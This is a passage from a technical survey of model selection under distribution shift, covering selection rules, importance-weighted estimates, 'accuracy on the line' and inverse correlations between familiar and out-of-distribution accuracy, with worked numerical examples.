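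The interval also reflects only the variation among targets within two datasets. Those targets are not fully independent, because the networks for different targets share most of their training environments. Training consisted of only 200 updates to the final part of a pretrained ResNet-18, and accuracy on the wildlife cameras was between 20% and 31%, so the result may not hold for better-trained networks.

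### Good rankings and poor choices

For all 14 targets, the new rule chose a setting that scored higher on the training environments than the one chosen by pooled validation, but only five of those settings were more accurate on the target. Zaveri suggests several possible reasons. The differences among the training environments may not resemble the difference between them and the target. The scores are also noisy, so the highest one may be partly due to luck. And each network in the second step trains on one fewer environment than the final network, which is what made leave-one-environment-out validation so misleading on Coloured MNIST.

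For VLCS and Office-Home, Zaveri measured the target accuracy of all 64 settings, so each score can be compared with the accuracy it should predict. The rank correlations below are averages over four targets. The last column shows how far the chosen setting fell short of the best of the 64, averaged over all eight targets.

| Score | Rank correlation, VLCS | Rank correlation, Office-Home | Shortfall of chosen setting |
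|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled validation | 0.806 | 0.941 | 0.943 points |
| Mean over withheld environments | 0.668 | 0.980 | 2.063 points |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.524 | 0.969 | 1.161 points |

Pooled validation ranked the settings well, which is a small-scale example of accuracy on the line. On Office-Home, the two leave-one-environment-out scores ranked them even better. But a score can have a high correlation just by separating bad settings from good ones, while a developer needs it to separate the best from the second best. The score with the highest correlation on Office-Home also had the largest average shortfall over the two datasets.

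Moving far down the pooled ranking seems risky, based on the 14 test targets. When the new rule's choice ranked between second and eighth by pooled validation, the rule gained on five targets and lost on three. When its choice ranked between ninth and sixteenth, it lost on all six targets. Zaveri later tried a shortlist of eight instead of 16 on all four datasets, and the rule lost 0.371 points on average. The rule makes different choices with a shorter list, so its results with eight candidates cannot be inferred from its results with 16.

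### Differences between random seeds

Target accuracy varies with the random seed even when the hyperparameters are fixed. When Zaveri retrained networks with the same setting and different seeds, the median standard deviation was 2.3 points on Terra Incognita and 1.2 points on SVIRO. An average over five seeds on Terra Incognita therefore has a standard error of about one point, roughly ten times the overall difference between the two selection rules.

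For 11 of the 14 targets, the seed also determined whether the setting chosen by the new rule did better or worse than the one chosen by pooled validation. A study that trained each chosen setting only once could therefore have reported either a gain or a loss on those targets.

D'Amour and colleagues would call this variation underspecification if the networks perform equally well on familiar data. Zaveri does not report how closely the retrained networks agreed there, so the experiment shows that the choice of seed affects results on new data, but not that validation would have failed to distinguish the networks.

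The spread among candidate models can be much larger, as it was for the ERM networks that Zhang and colleagues tested on tumour images, where frozen Bonsai features reduced it considerably. A bad choice does less harm when the candidates differ less, and reducing their differences may be easier than finding a better selection rule.

### Selection with and without group labels

When the spurious cue is known, the developer can label it in the validation set and select a model by worst-group accuracy. The labels identify the cue that should not affect the answer, which is information that the selection rules in DomainBed lack. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings for Just Train Twice by average accuracy instead, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell by about 24 points.

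Worst-class accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any one label, is a possible substitute for worst-group accuracy that does not require group labels. Suppose 15% of the people in a set of portraits are blond. One model is right on 80% of the blond portraits and 96% of the others, and a second is right on 90% and 93%. Selecting by average accuracy would pick the first model (93.6% to 92.6%), while selecting by worst-class accuracy would pick the second (90% to 80%). If blond men are the worst group, as in CelebA, the second model may well be better for them too, since it is more accurate on blond portraits overall.

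Worst-class accuracy is a weaker substitute for worst-group accuracy when the model relies on a spurious cue than when it neglects a label. In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of the birds of each kind have the matching background. A model that used only the background would have a worst-class accuracy of 95% on a random sample of that set, but a worst-group accuracy of zero. On the benchmark's validation set, where half the birds of each kind have the wrong background, the same model's worst-class accuracy would be 50%, which would expose the problem. Good results from selecting models by worst-class accuracy on that validation set may therefore depend on how it was balanced, which required knowing about the background.

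### Estimates from unlabelled test data

A hospital that wants to use a classifier often has plenty of its own images but no labels for them. The developer can use these images to estimate how well each candidate would do there. Importance weighting does this by giving more weight to the validation examples that are typical of the new hospital:

estimated test loss = (1/*n*) Σ *w*(*x*ᵢ) · ℓ(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ), where *w*(*x*) = *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)

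Here *p*(*x*) is how likely an input *x* is in the training distribution, and *q*(*x*) is how likely it is in the test distribution. The estimate is right on average if the relation between input and label is the same in both distributions and every kind of input in the test distribution also occurs in training.

In the invented set of 1,000 photographs of cows and camels, 50 show an animal on the unusual background. Suppose 95% of the photographs in the new environment do. Each of the 50 then gets a weight of 19, and each of the others gets a weight of 1/19. The estimated accuracy of the background classifier drops from 95% to 5%, the correct figure for the new environment, and that of the shape classifier stays at 90%. But the estimate now depends almost entirely on 50 photographs, and it could not be calculated if the validation set contained no such photographs.

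You, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, try to make such estimates more stable. Their method, Deep Embedded Validation, calculates the weights from the features of the candidate network instead of the raw images. It trains a small classifier to tell training images from test images by these features, and converts its probabilities into weights:

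*w*(*x*) = (*n*_train/*n*_test) · P(test | features of *x*) / P(training | features of *x*)

Extreme weights are less common when the weights are computed from features rather than raw images, because the two distributions usually overlap more in the features, especially if training has made the features of the two environments similar. The method also uses the fact that the weights should average 1. If they average more than 1 in a sample, the estimated loss is probably too high, and the method corrects it. The correction multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the weights and the weighted losses, so a correlation of 0.8 would cut the variance to 36% of its original value. You et al. report that the models selected this way came close to those selected with test labels.

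The shift can also be undetectable from a model's features. If the background classifier's features describe only grass and sand, they have the same distribution in both environments, because half of the photographs in each show grass. All the weights are then 1, and the model's estimated accuracy is 95% when its actual accuracy would be 5%. Real networks usually keep some information about the animal, as the experiments with retrained last layers showed, so the error should be smaller. But the estimate is least reliable for the candidate models that have learned least about the core cue.

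On Coloured MNIST, the method would fail even with perfect weights, because the label for a given image changes between environments. Shape and colour disagree in 32.5% of the training images and 70% of the test images, so the weights make the training images where they disagree count more. Colour predicts the label correctly in 65% of those images. The weighted accuracy estimates would therefore be 74% for the colour model and 53% for the shape model, when their true test accuracies are 10% and 75%.

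### Learning which training method to use

A developer also has to choose a training method, and comparing many of them takes time. *OOD-Chameleon* (Jiang and Teney, 2025) trains a small network to predict a suitable method from a description of the dataset, before any model is trained on it. The candidates are ERM, group DRO, repeating examples from small groups (oversampling), discarding examples from large groups (undersampling), and logit adjustment, which makes the model separate small groups by a wider margin.

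To produce training data for this selector, they sampled hundreds of smaller datasets from CelebA. These varied in size and in three kinds of imbalance: how often the spurious cue agreed with the label, how common each label was, and how common each value of the cue was. They trained a model with each of the five methods on every dataset and measured its worst-group error. A method counted as suitable if its error was within five percentage points of the lowest. They then trained the selector to predict the suitable methods from six numbers: the three imbalances, the size of the dataset, the number of input features, and a measure of how easy the spurious cue was to detect.

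The table shows the average worst-group error on datasets not used to train the selector. The selector was trained only on CelebA, so the MetaShift rows test it on a different collection. The third column uses the single method that performed best on the test datasets.

| Datasets and pretrained network | Random method | Best single method | Learned selector | Best method for each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
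| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 53.4% | 49.8% | 47.7% | 44.9% |
| CelebA, CLIP | 45.4% | 41.4% | 39.1% | 36.3% |
| MetaShift, ResNet-18 | 43.1% | 40.1% | 39.0% | 36.4% |
| MetaShift, CLIP | 32.3% | 28.0% | 27.2% | 24.5% |

The selector beat the best single method by 0.8 to 2.3 points, which is between a quarter and a half of the possible improvement. Its success on MetaShift suggests that what it learned applies beyond CelebA.

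A decision tree did almost as well as the network, and its rules are easier to read. When the imbalance was severe, it recommended undersampling for fairly large datasets and logit adjustment for small ones. This makes sense because undersampling a small dataset leaves little to train on. For mild imbalances, it recommended ERM or oversampling.

Bell and colleagues also choose a method by its past results, but they must first train networks on the new dataset to measure the difficulty *K*. Jiang and Teney avoid this step, but their selector cannot determine whether a correlation is spurious, so someone must still name the spurious cue and then label or estimate it in the training data. They trained the selector on datasets with two labels and two values of the cue, resampled from a few existing collections, and leave tests on naturally occurring shifts, such as those in WILDS, to future work.

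### Choosing the selection rule

Zaveri tested whether developers can choose a selection rule by how well it did in published comparisons, using the four image datasets and ten rules, including pooled validation. For each dataset, the procedure picked the rule with the best average result on the other three. Compared with pooled validation, the chosen rule scored 1.857 points lower on VLCS and 0.251 lower on SVIRO, but 0.204 higher on Office-Home and 0.205 higher on Terra Incognita. On average, it scored 0.425 points lower, so past success was a poor guide here, though four datasets are too few to show that it always is.

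The small number of datasets limits these comparisons more than the number of networks does. DomainBed's 45,900 networks give precise averages for seven datasets, but the ranking of rules on another dataset depends on how its environments differ. The success of pooled validation across visual styles is therefore little evidence that it would work at a hospital where the correlation between scanner and disease has reversed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also doubt that some of the benchmark tasks are realistic, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons could collect and label a few.

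A developer needs more labels to choose between models when their accuracies are closer. On 20 labelled test images from Coloured MNIST, the colour model would get about two right and the shape model about 15, so 20 labels are enough to choose between them. Detecting a difference of one percentage point between two models with around 90% accuracy could require several thousand labelled images, and it may be better to use most of those for training.

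## Surveys of many trained models: does familiar accuracy predict accuracy elsewhere?

A developer would need no labelled test images if the most accurate model on familiar data were also the most accurate elsewhere. Studies that compare selection rules test this on a few candidate models at a time. Other researchers have looked for a pattern across hundreds or thousands of trained models.

### Fitting a line through the models

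Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large convolutional networks. For each pair of distributions, they followed three steps:

1. Train many models on data from the first distribution, varying the architecture, the training algorithm, the amount of data and the random seed.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on new data from the first distribution and on data from the second.
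3. Plot each model as a point, with in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis and out-of-distribution accuracy on the vertical axis, and fit a straight line.

Before fitting the line, they rescaled both accuracies with the probit transform. The probit of an accuracy is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a straight line through the raw percentages could hold only over a limited range. The transform stretches the scale near 100%, and the transformed points fitted a line much more closely.

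The table shows some of the results. R² is the share of the variation in one accuracy that a linear fit on the other accounts for.

| Training data | Test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CINIC-10, ImageNet pictures with the same labels | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
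| ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| YCB-Objects, rendered objects | The same objects with altered lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
| FMoW satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam wildlife cameras, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

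Most models lost accuracy on the new data, but the drop was predictable from their accuracy on the familiar data. Changing the hyperparameters, training for longer or using only part of the CIFAR-10 training set moved a model along the line relating the two accuracies.

Some shifts were exceptions. On Camelyon17, the tumour images from several hospitals, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation. A line also fit poorly (R² = 0.44) when Miller and colleagues added independent noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images. The fit was much better (R² = 0.93) when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images.

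Networks pretrained on ImageNet followed the same line as the other models on CIFAR-10.2 and FMoW, but a different line on the wildlife camera images. One conjecture is that ImageNet shows animals from more viewpoints than the training cameras do.

### How a line can arise

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of the line. The inputs for one label form a bell-shaped cloud around a centre μ, and those for the other label form one around −μ. Both clouds have spread σ. In the new environment, the centre moves to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the spread becomes γσ. They prove that a linear classifier then satisfies

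probit(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(familiar accuracy)

The error in this approximation shrinks as the number of inputs grows. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a classifier with 80% accuracy on familiar data has about 72% accuracy on the new data, and one with 95% accuracy on familiar data has about 87.5%.

The proof assumes that Δ is independent of the classifier. With thousands of input dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any classifier's weights, so a shift along it hardly changes the predictions. But when a spurious cue reverses, the inputs shift along a direction that the classifiers do use.

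Suppose a classifier has three inputs, each with a standard deviation of 1. The core cue averages +1 for one label and −1 for the other. The spurious cue does the same in the training data, but its averages swap in the new environment. The third input is noise unrelated to the label. The classifier's weights on these inputs determine its accuracy in each environment.

| Model | Core weight | Spurious weight | Noise weight | Familiar accuracy | New accuracy |
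|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 91.0% | 67.3% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 92.1% | 50.0% |
| D | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 84.1% | 63.1% |
| E | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 74.4% | 58.6% |

Models A, B and C differ only in how much they use the spurious cue, and among them new accuracy falls as familiar accuracy rises. Models B, D and E use the two cues in the same proportion and differ only in how much noise they let in. On probit axes, these three lie exactly on a line with a slope of one third. A survey of models like B, D and E would find a perfect correlation, even though all of them depend on a cue that reverses.

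Models with higher familiar accuracy may also do better in a new environment because no spurious cue has changed there in a harmful way, or because the models all rely on the changed cue to a similar degree. The second explanation is plausible for real networks, since *Spuriosity Rankings* compared 89 models and found that they tend to depend on surroundings for the same categories.

### What readers inferred from the line

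Miller and colleagues say that when the line holds for a shift, researchers can pick the best model for the new data by picking the best one on familiar data. They also say that not all shifts produce a line, and that researchers should not work only on familiar accuracy.

In 2022, Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned many pretrained networks and found that familiar accuracy and accuracy elsewhere rose together along a line on only some datasets. But they reported no case in which models with higher familiar accuracy did worse elsewhere, and they advised practitioners who want robustness to concentrate on familiar accuracy. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that researchers have often taken this linear pattern, called "accuracy on the line", as evidence that harmful spurious cues are uncommon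 in practice.

### Falling lines on tumour images

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for an inverse correlation on Camelyon17. They took ten DenseNet-121 networks that differed only in their seeds and froze the features. They then retrained each network's last layer with ten new seeds, for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 ERM models.

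They also trained last layers in sets of 24 with an added penalty that makes the members of a set differ:

loss = classification loss + λ Σ *g*ᵢ · *g*ⱼ, summing over all images and all pairs of layers

Here *g*ᵢ is the gradient of layer *i*'s highest score with respect to the features, which indicates which features the layer responds to. The product of two layers' gradients is large when both respond to the same features, so the penalty pushes the layers towards different ones.

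Within nearly all of the ten networks, new accuracy fell as familiar accuracy rose among the ERM models trained for different lengths of time, although their familiar accuracies covered only a narrow range. The layers trained with the penalty covered a wider range and made the pattern obvious. Their new accuracy first rose with familiar accuracy, then peaked and fell.

Teney and colleagues then showed how a survey could miss this. They plotted all ten networks together, using only the ERM models trained for ten passes. The falling lines disappeared, leaving a vertical band like the one Wenzel and colleagues had found. The models in it had similar familiar accuracy but very different accuracy at the new hospital. The differences between networks are larger than the trend within each one, so a plot that mixes networks and fixes the training time hides the trend.

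The clearest evidence comes from last layers that a developer would not ordinarily train. It still shows that a last layer using the same features can be less accurate on familiar data but more accurate at the new hospital, and that selecting by familiar accuracy would reject that layer.

Teney and colleagues found that accuracy on shifted data tended to fall as familiar accuracy rose, to varying degrees, on four of five further datasets. These experiments used ordinary training methods, ten seeds and every checkpoint. On WildTime-arXiv, which tests changes over time, and on Waterbirds, the checkpoints with the highest familiar accuracy did not do best on the shifted data. The Waterbirds result is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because Sagawa and colleagues designed that dataset around a misleading background.

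A survey can also miss a trade-off because of the models it discards. Lynch and colleagues tuned every method on Spawrious for familiar accuracy, which left the familiar scores almost equal, and reported no correlation between familiar and test accuracy. Teney and colleagues object that this range of familiar accuracy is too narrow for any trend to appear.

### A cue that only becomes noisier

A spurious cue can produce a falling trend without reversing. Teney and colleagues prove that adding a spurious feature to a linear regression can lower its loss on familiar data and raise it elsewhere. A simple case has a core cue *x*, a label *y* and a spurious cue *s*:

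*y* = *x* + ε and *s* = *y* + αη

Here ε and η are independent noise with variance 1, and α is 1 in the training data. A model that uses only *x* has a squared error of 1 in every environment. The best model for the training data predicts *x* + 0.5(*s* − *x*), which has an error of 0.5. In another environment its error is 0.25 + 0.25α². Once α exceeds about 1.73, this model is worse than the one that ignores *s*, because it gives *s* too much weight, even though *s* is still informative about the answer. At α = 3 its error is 2.5.

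### Noisy labels and irrelevant inputs

Spurious cues are one cause of a negative correlation between familiar and out-of-distribution accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) report in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which are inputs irrelevant to the task, can also be enough to cause one. For linear classifiers, they prove a lower bound on the out-of-distribution error and characterise the noise and nuisance features that make this error large.

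An invented example shows how the two can combine. Suppose an early checkpoint uses only core cues and is 84.1% accurate everywhere. With further training, the network learns the core cues well enough to reach 93.3% accuracy from them alone, but it also memorises some wrongly labelled examples by putting weight on a nuisance input. In familiar data this input hardly varies. It adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a score whose own noise has a standard deviation of 1, so familiar accuracy is still 93.2%. If the input varies 20 times as much in the new environment, accuracy there is only 74.9%. The further training has then raised familiar accuracy by about nine points while lowering accuracy in the new environment by about the same amount.

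This failure can occur without a spurious cue, but Sanyal and colleagues add that spurious cues can make it worse because they overshadow the more complex core cues, leaving more of the input to act as nuisance features. A falling line is therefore evidence that familiar accuracy is a poor guide, but it does not show why.

### Searching for the images where better models do worse

Kaplun and colleagues had found a subset of CIFAR images on which models with higher familiar accuracy scored lower, even though the overall trend was positive. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues developed a general method, OODSelect, to search for such subsets:

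1. Train many models on the familiar data and measure each one's accuracy on held-out familiar examples.
2. Record which models classify each example from the new environment correctly.
3. Give every new example *j* a weight *s*ⱼ between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights by gradient descent.
4. Measure the correlation on the chosen examples with models that played no part in choosing them.

The weights in the third step minimise

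corr(*a*, *a*ₛ) + λ(*S* − Σ *s*ⱼ)²

where *a* lists the models' familiar accuracies, *a*ₛ lists their accuracies on the weighted examples, both on the probit scale, and *S* is the number of examples wanted. The first term looks for examples on which better models do worse, and the second keeps the subset at the chosen size.

The table shows the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower, which is Salaudeen and colleagues' cutoff for calling a trend inverse.

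| Data from the new environment | Examples | Largest inverse subset | Share | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a fifth collection | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% | 1,800 |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% | 2,804 |
| VLCS, photographs from LabelMe | 2,656 | 800 | 30% | 4,200 |
| Terra Incognita, one camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% | 2,980 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% | 944 |
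| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% | 944 |
| CivilComments, online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% | 710 |

A correlation of −0.3 is weak, since familiar accuracy then accounts for only 9% of the variation. Some subsets had much stronger negative correlations. On the X-rays, where the task was to detect any abnormality, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole set and −0.60 on the 55,000 selected images. At the wildlife camera location, it was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000. On PACS, it was 0.81 overall and about zero even on a subset with 60% of the sketches.

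Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation of the full set, so small subset size alone does not produce the effect. Subsets of the examples that models most often misclassified had correlations near zero. Subsets of the examples farthest from the training data, as measured by CLIP's features, often had positive correlations. Using ranks instead of accuracies led to the same conclusions, so a few unusual models do not explain the trends.

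### Would any search find a falling trend?

With enough examples, a search can find a negative correlation by chance. If each model's answer to each image were a coin toss, the weaker models would still get some images right that the stronger ones got wrong, and selecting those images would produce a negative correlation. It would disappear when new models were tested on the same images, because their answers would be new coin tosses. Salaudeen and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the final correlations on models not used in the search.

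Those models could still closely resemble the ones used in the search, as two sizes of ResNet do. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore ran a further test in which each family of models, such as ResNets, appeared only in the search or only in the final test. The conclusions held, though the trends changed in strength. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, at least for the X-rays, where the inverse trend was strongest.

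Checking the pattern on held-out models does not rule out wrong labels as its cause. In a task with two labels, a model that is right on 90% of correctly labelled images will agree with only 10% of the labels on mislabelled ones, while a weaker model that is right on 70% will agree with 30%. Better models therefore score lower on mislabelled images, and this will also be true of new models. The test with the most misclassified examples does not settle whether wrong labels are the cause, because images that almost every model gets wrong barely distinguish between models.

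If a fraction *m* of a subset has wrong labels and the images are otherwise alike, a model with true accuracy *a* scores

(1 − *m*)*a* + *m*(1 − *a*)

This falls as *a* rises only if *m* is above one half. For the X-ray subset, more than 27,500 labels, or 38% of the entire test set, would have to be wrong. That is hard to believe, but wrong labels could account for a subset as small as the 250 sketches from PACS.

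Another result suggests that the labels in the selected subsets are not mostly wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models that they had not trained on these tasks, and accuracy on the subsets rose with accuracy on the familiar data, with correlations of at least 0.62. If most labels in a subset were wrong, better models should have scored lower on it. Salaudeen and colleagues do not conclude that these models resist spurious cues, because both sets of images are unfamiliar to the models, or both may have been in their training data.

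The cues responsible are harder to identify. In the X-ray collection, the selected images differed from the full set in patients' sex and race, the presence of medical devices, and some diagnoses. A label for other pleural conditions applied to 68% of the selected images and 61% of all images, while the share without any finding was almost the same in both sets. For the photographs, Salaudeen and colleagues had language models propose descriptions of the selected images, but judged the descriptions unreliable. They included "frost" and "motion blur" for the wildlife cameras, but also "x-ray or radiographic" for ordinary photographs in VLCS.

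A correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy changes. As familiar accuracy rises, accuracy falls on the selected X-rays, which make up 77% of the set, but rises on the set as a whole. Accuracy on the remaining 23% must therefore rise more than three times as fast as it falls on the selected images. For example, a model with higher familiar accuracy might lose two points on the selected images and gain 15 on the rest, for a net gain of about two points. The losses could be small for each patient group and still form a consistent trend.

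### Are the benchmarks testing for spurious cues?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the line reflects the choice of test data. They call a benchmark meant to measure robustness to spurious cues misspecified if it contains no shift that makes relying on those cues harmful. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) explains that in such a benchmark, a model that uses every correlation in the training data still does well in the new environment.

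An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, says that for a benchmark to be useful, the relation between the spurious cue and the label must reverse in the test data, or the cue must become sufficiently noisy compared with its signal. In the regression above, the second condition holds once α exceeds 1.73. In Coloured MNIST, relying on colour would improve test accuracy if colour agreed with 80% of the test labels, but it lowers accuracy in the actual test environment, where colour agrees with 10%.

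Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features, and showed that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the datasets they checked from the DomainBed and WILDS collections still show the line, which suggests that they are misspecified as tests of that reliance. The surveys described above found the same pattern in some of these datasets. FMoW has an R² of 0.984, and PACS and Terra Incognita have correlations of 0.81 and 0.89 on their usual test environments.

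Other researchers reached a similar view by looking at how the datasets were built. Lynch and colleagues note that the test images in FMoW are several years newer than the training images but do not reverse a correlation found in training. They say that the DomainBed datasets other than Coloured MNIST do not focus on spurious correlations either. *OoD-Bench* sorts benchmarks into two groups by the dominant kind of shift, and finds that methods that help with one kind have limitations on the other. Misspecification could also help explain why specialised methods did not clearly beat ERM in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*.

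However, the line is an imperfect test of a benchmark. Models B, D and E lie exactly on a rising line even though the cue reverses, so an audit has to include models that differ in how much they use the cue. A benchmark without a line isn't necessarily good either, because pixel noise can weaken the correlation and nuisance features can reverse it.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, when building new benchmarks. Such an event can change which patients a hospital examines, and therefore how a cue relates to a disease, without a researcher choosing the size of the change.

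### The reply for the older view

A defender of accuracy on the line can point out that the satellite and wildlife datasets come from real applications, and that nobody built them to be easy. Their test data differ from the training data in ways that a user would encounter. If researchers keep only the benchmarks where familiar accuracy fails to predict accuracy elsewhere, they can no longer tell how often it fails.

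The same defence applies to OODSelect. A developer who cares about average accuracy in an environment like the full test set should choose the model that does best on that set, even if a search can find images on which it does worse. On this view, a correlation that still helps on average in the new environment is not spurious in any sense that matters to the user.

Salaudeen and colleagues answer that average accuracy can make a harmful correlation look harmless. For example, a link between gender and occupation may exist in both the training and the test data because the same social bias shaped both. A model that uses the link will score well overall but perform poorly for people who do not fit it. The two sides thus disagree partly about whether average accuracy is the right target. Data on how models fail in practice would not narrow that disagreement, though they could narrow the one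 about how common harmful shifts are.

The critics also have no replacement for familiar accuracy. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that there is no reliable way to identify the models that will do well elsewhere. A developer has little use for knowing that some less accurate model would do better at the new hospital without knowing which one. Teney and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how common inverse correlations are.

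### From a correlation to a choice

Even a strong correlation may say little about the last few candidates. A survey usually includes poor models as well as good ones, while a developer chooses among models with similar familiar accuracy. If the scatter around the line is the same everywhere, a correlation *r* across all models becomes

*r*′ = *rk* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*k*²)

among candidates whose familiar accuracies have only *k* times the spread. Suppose *k* is one fifth. The correlation of 0.86 for the X-rays would drop to 0.32, so familiar accuracy would account for about a tenth of the differences between the candidates at the new hospital. The almost perfect correlation for CIFAR-10.2 would only drop to 0.96.

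Even when the line fits very well, a small difference in familiar accuracy may not predict which model will do better on new data. With the slope of 0.7 used earlier, familiar accuracies of 95.0% and 95.5% predict new accuracies of 87.5% and 88.2%. Miller and colleagues conjecture that, for some shifts, ERM models stay within one percentage point of the predicted accuracy. Even within that range, the ranking would reverse if the first model scored half a point above its prediction and the second half a point below.

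The line can also mislead as a measure of robustness. Miller and colleagues suggest that a training method improves robustness as such only if its models lie above the ERM line, but they note that a model that sometimes answers at random can lie above it too. If coin tosses replace half the answers of the model with accuracies of 95% and 87.5% in a two-label task, its accuracies fall to 72.5% and about 69%. The line predicts about 66% for a familiar accuracy of 72.5%, so the model now lies above the line even though it is less accurate on both kinds of data.

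A developer needs labelled data from another environment to check whether a line exists, and those labels could be used to choose a model directly. The line is more useful for environments that have no labels yet. Miller and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 models followed lines on several different test sets, and they consider it reasonable to expect the same of similar shifts. A developer with labelled images from three hospitals could therefore plot the candidate models' accuracy at each hospital against their familiar accuracy, showing each training run's checkpoints separately so that a falling trend within a run stays visible. If new accuracy rises with familiar accuracy at all three, it is reasonable to choose by familiar accuracy for a fourth hospital that differs in the same ways. If the fourth hospital has a new scanner that the other three lack, their lines provide little evidence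 about it.
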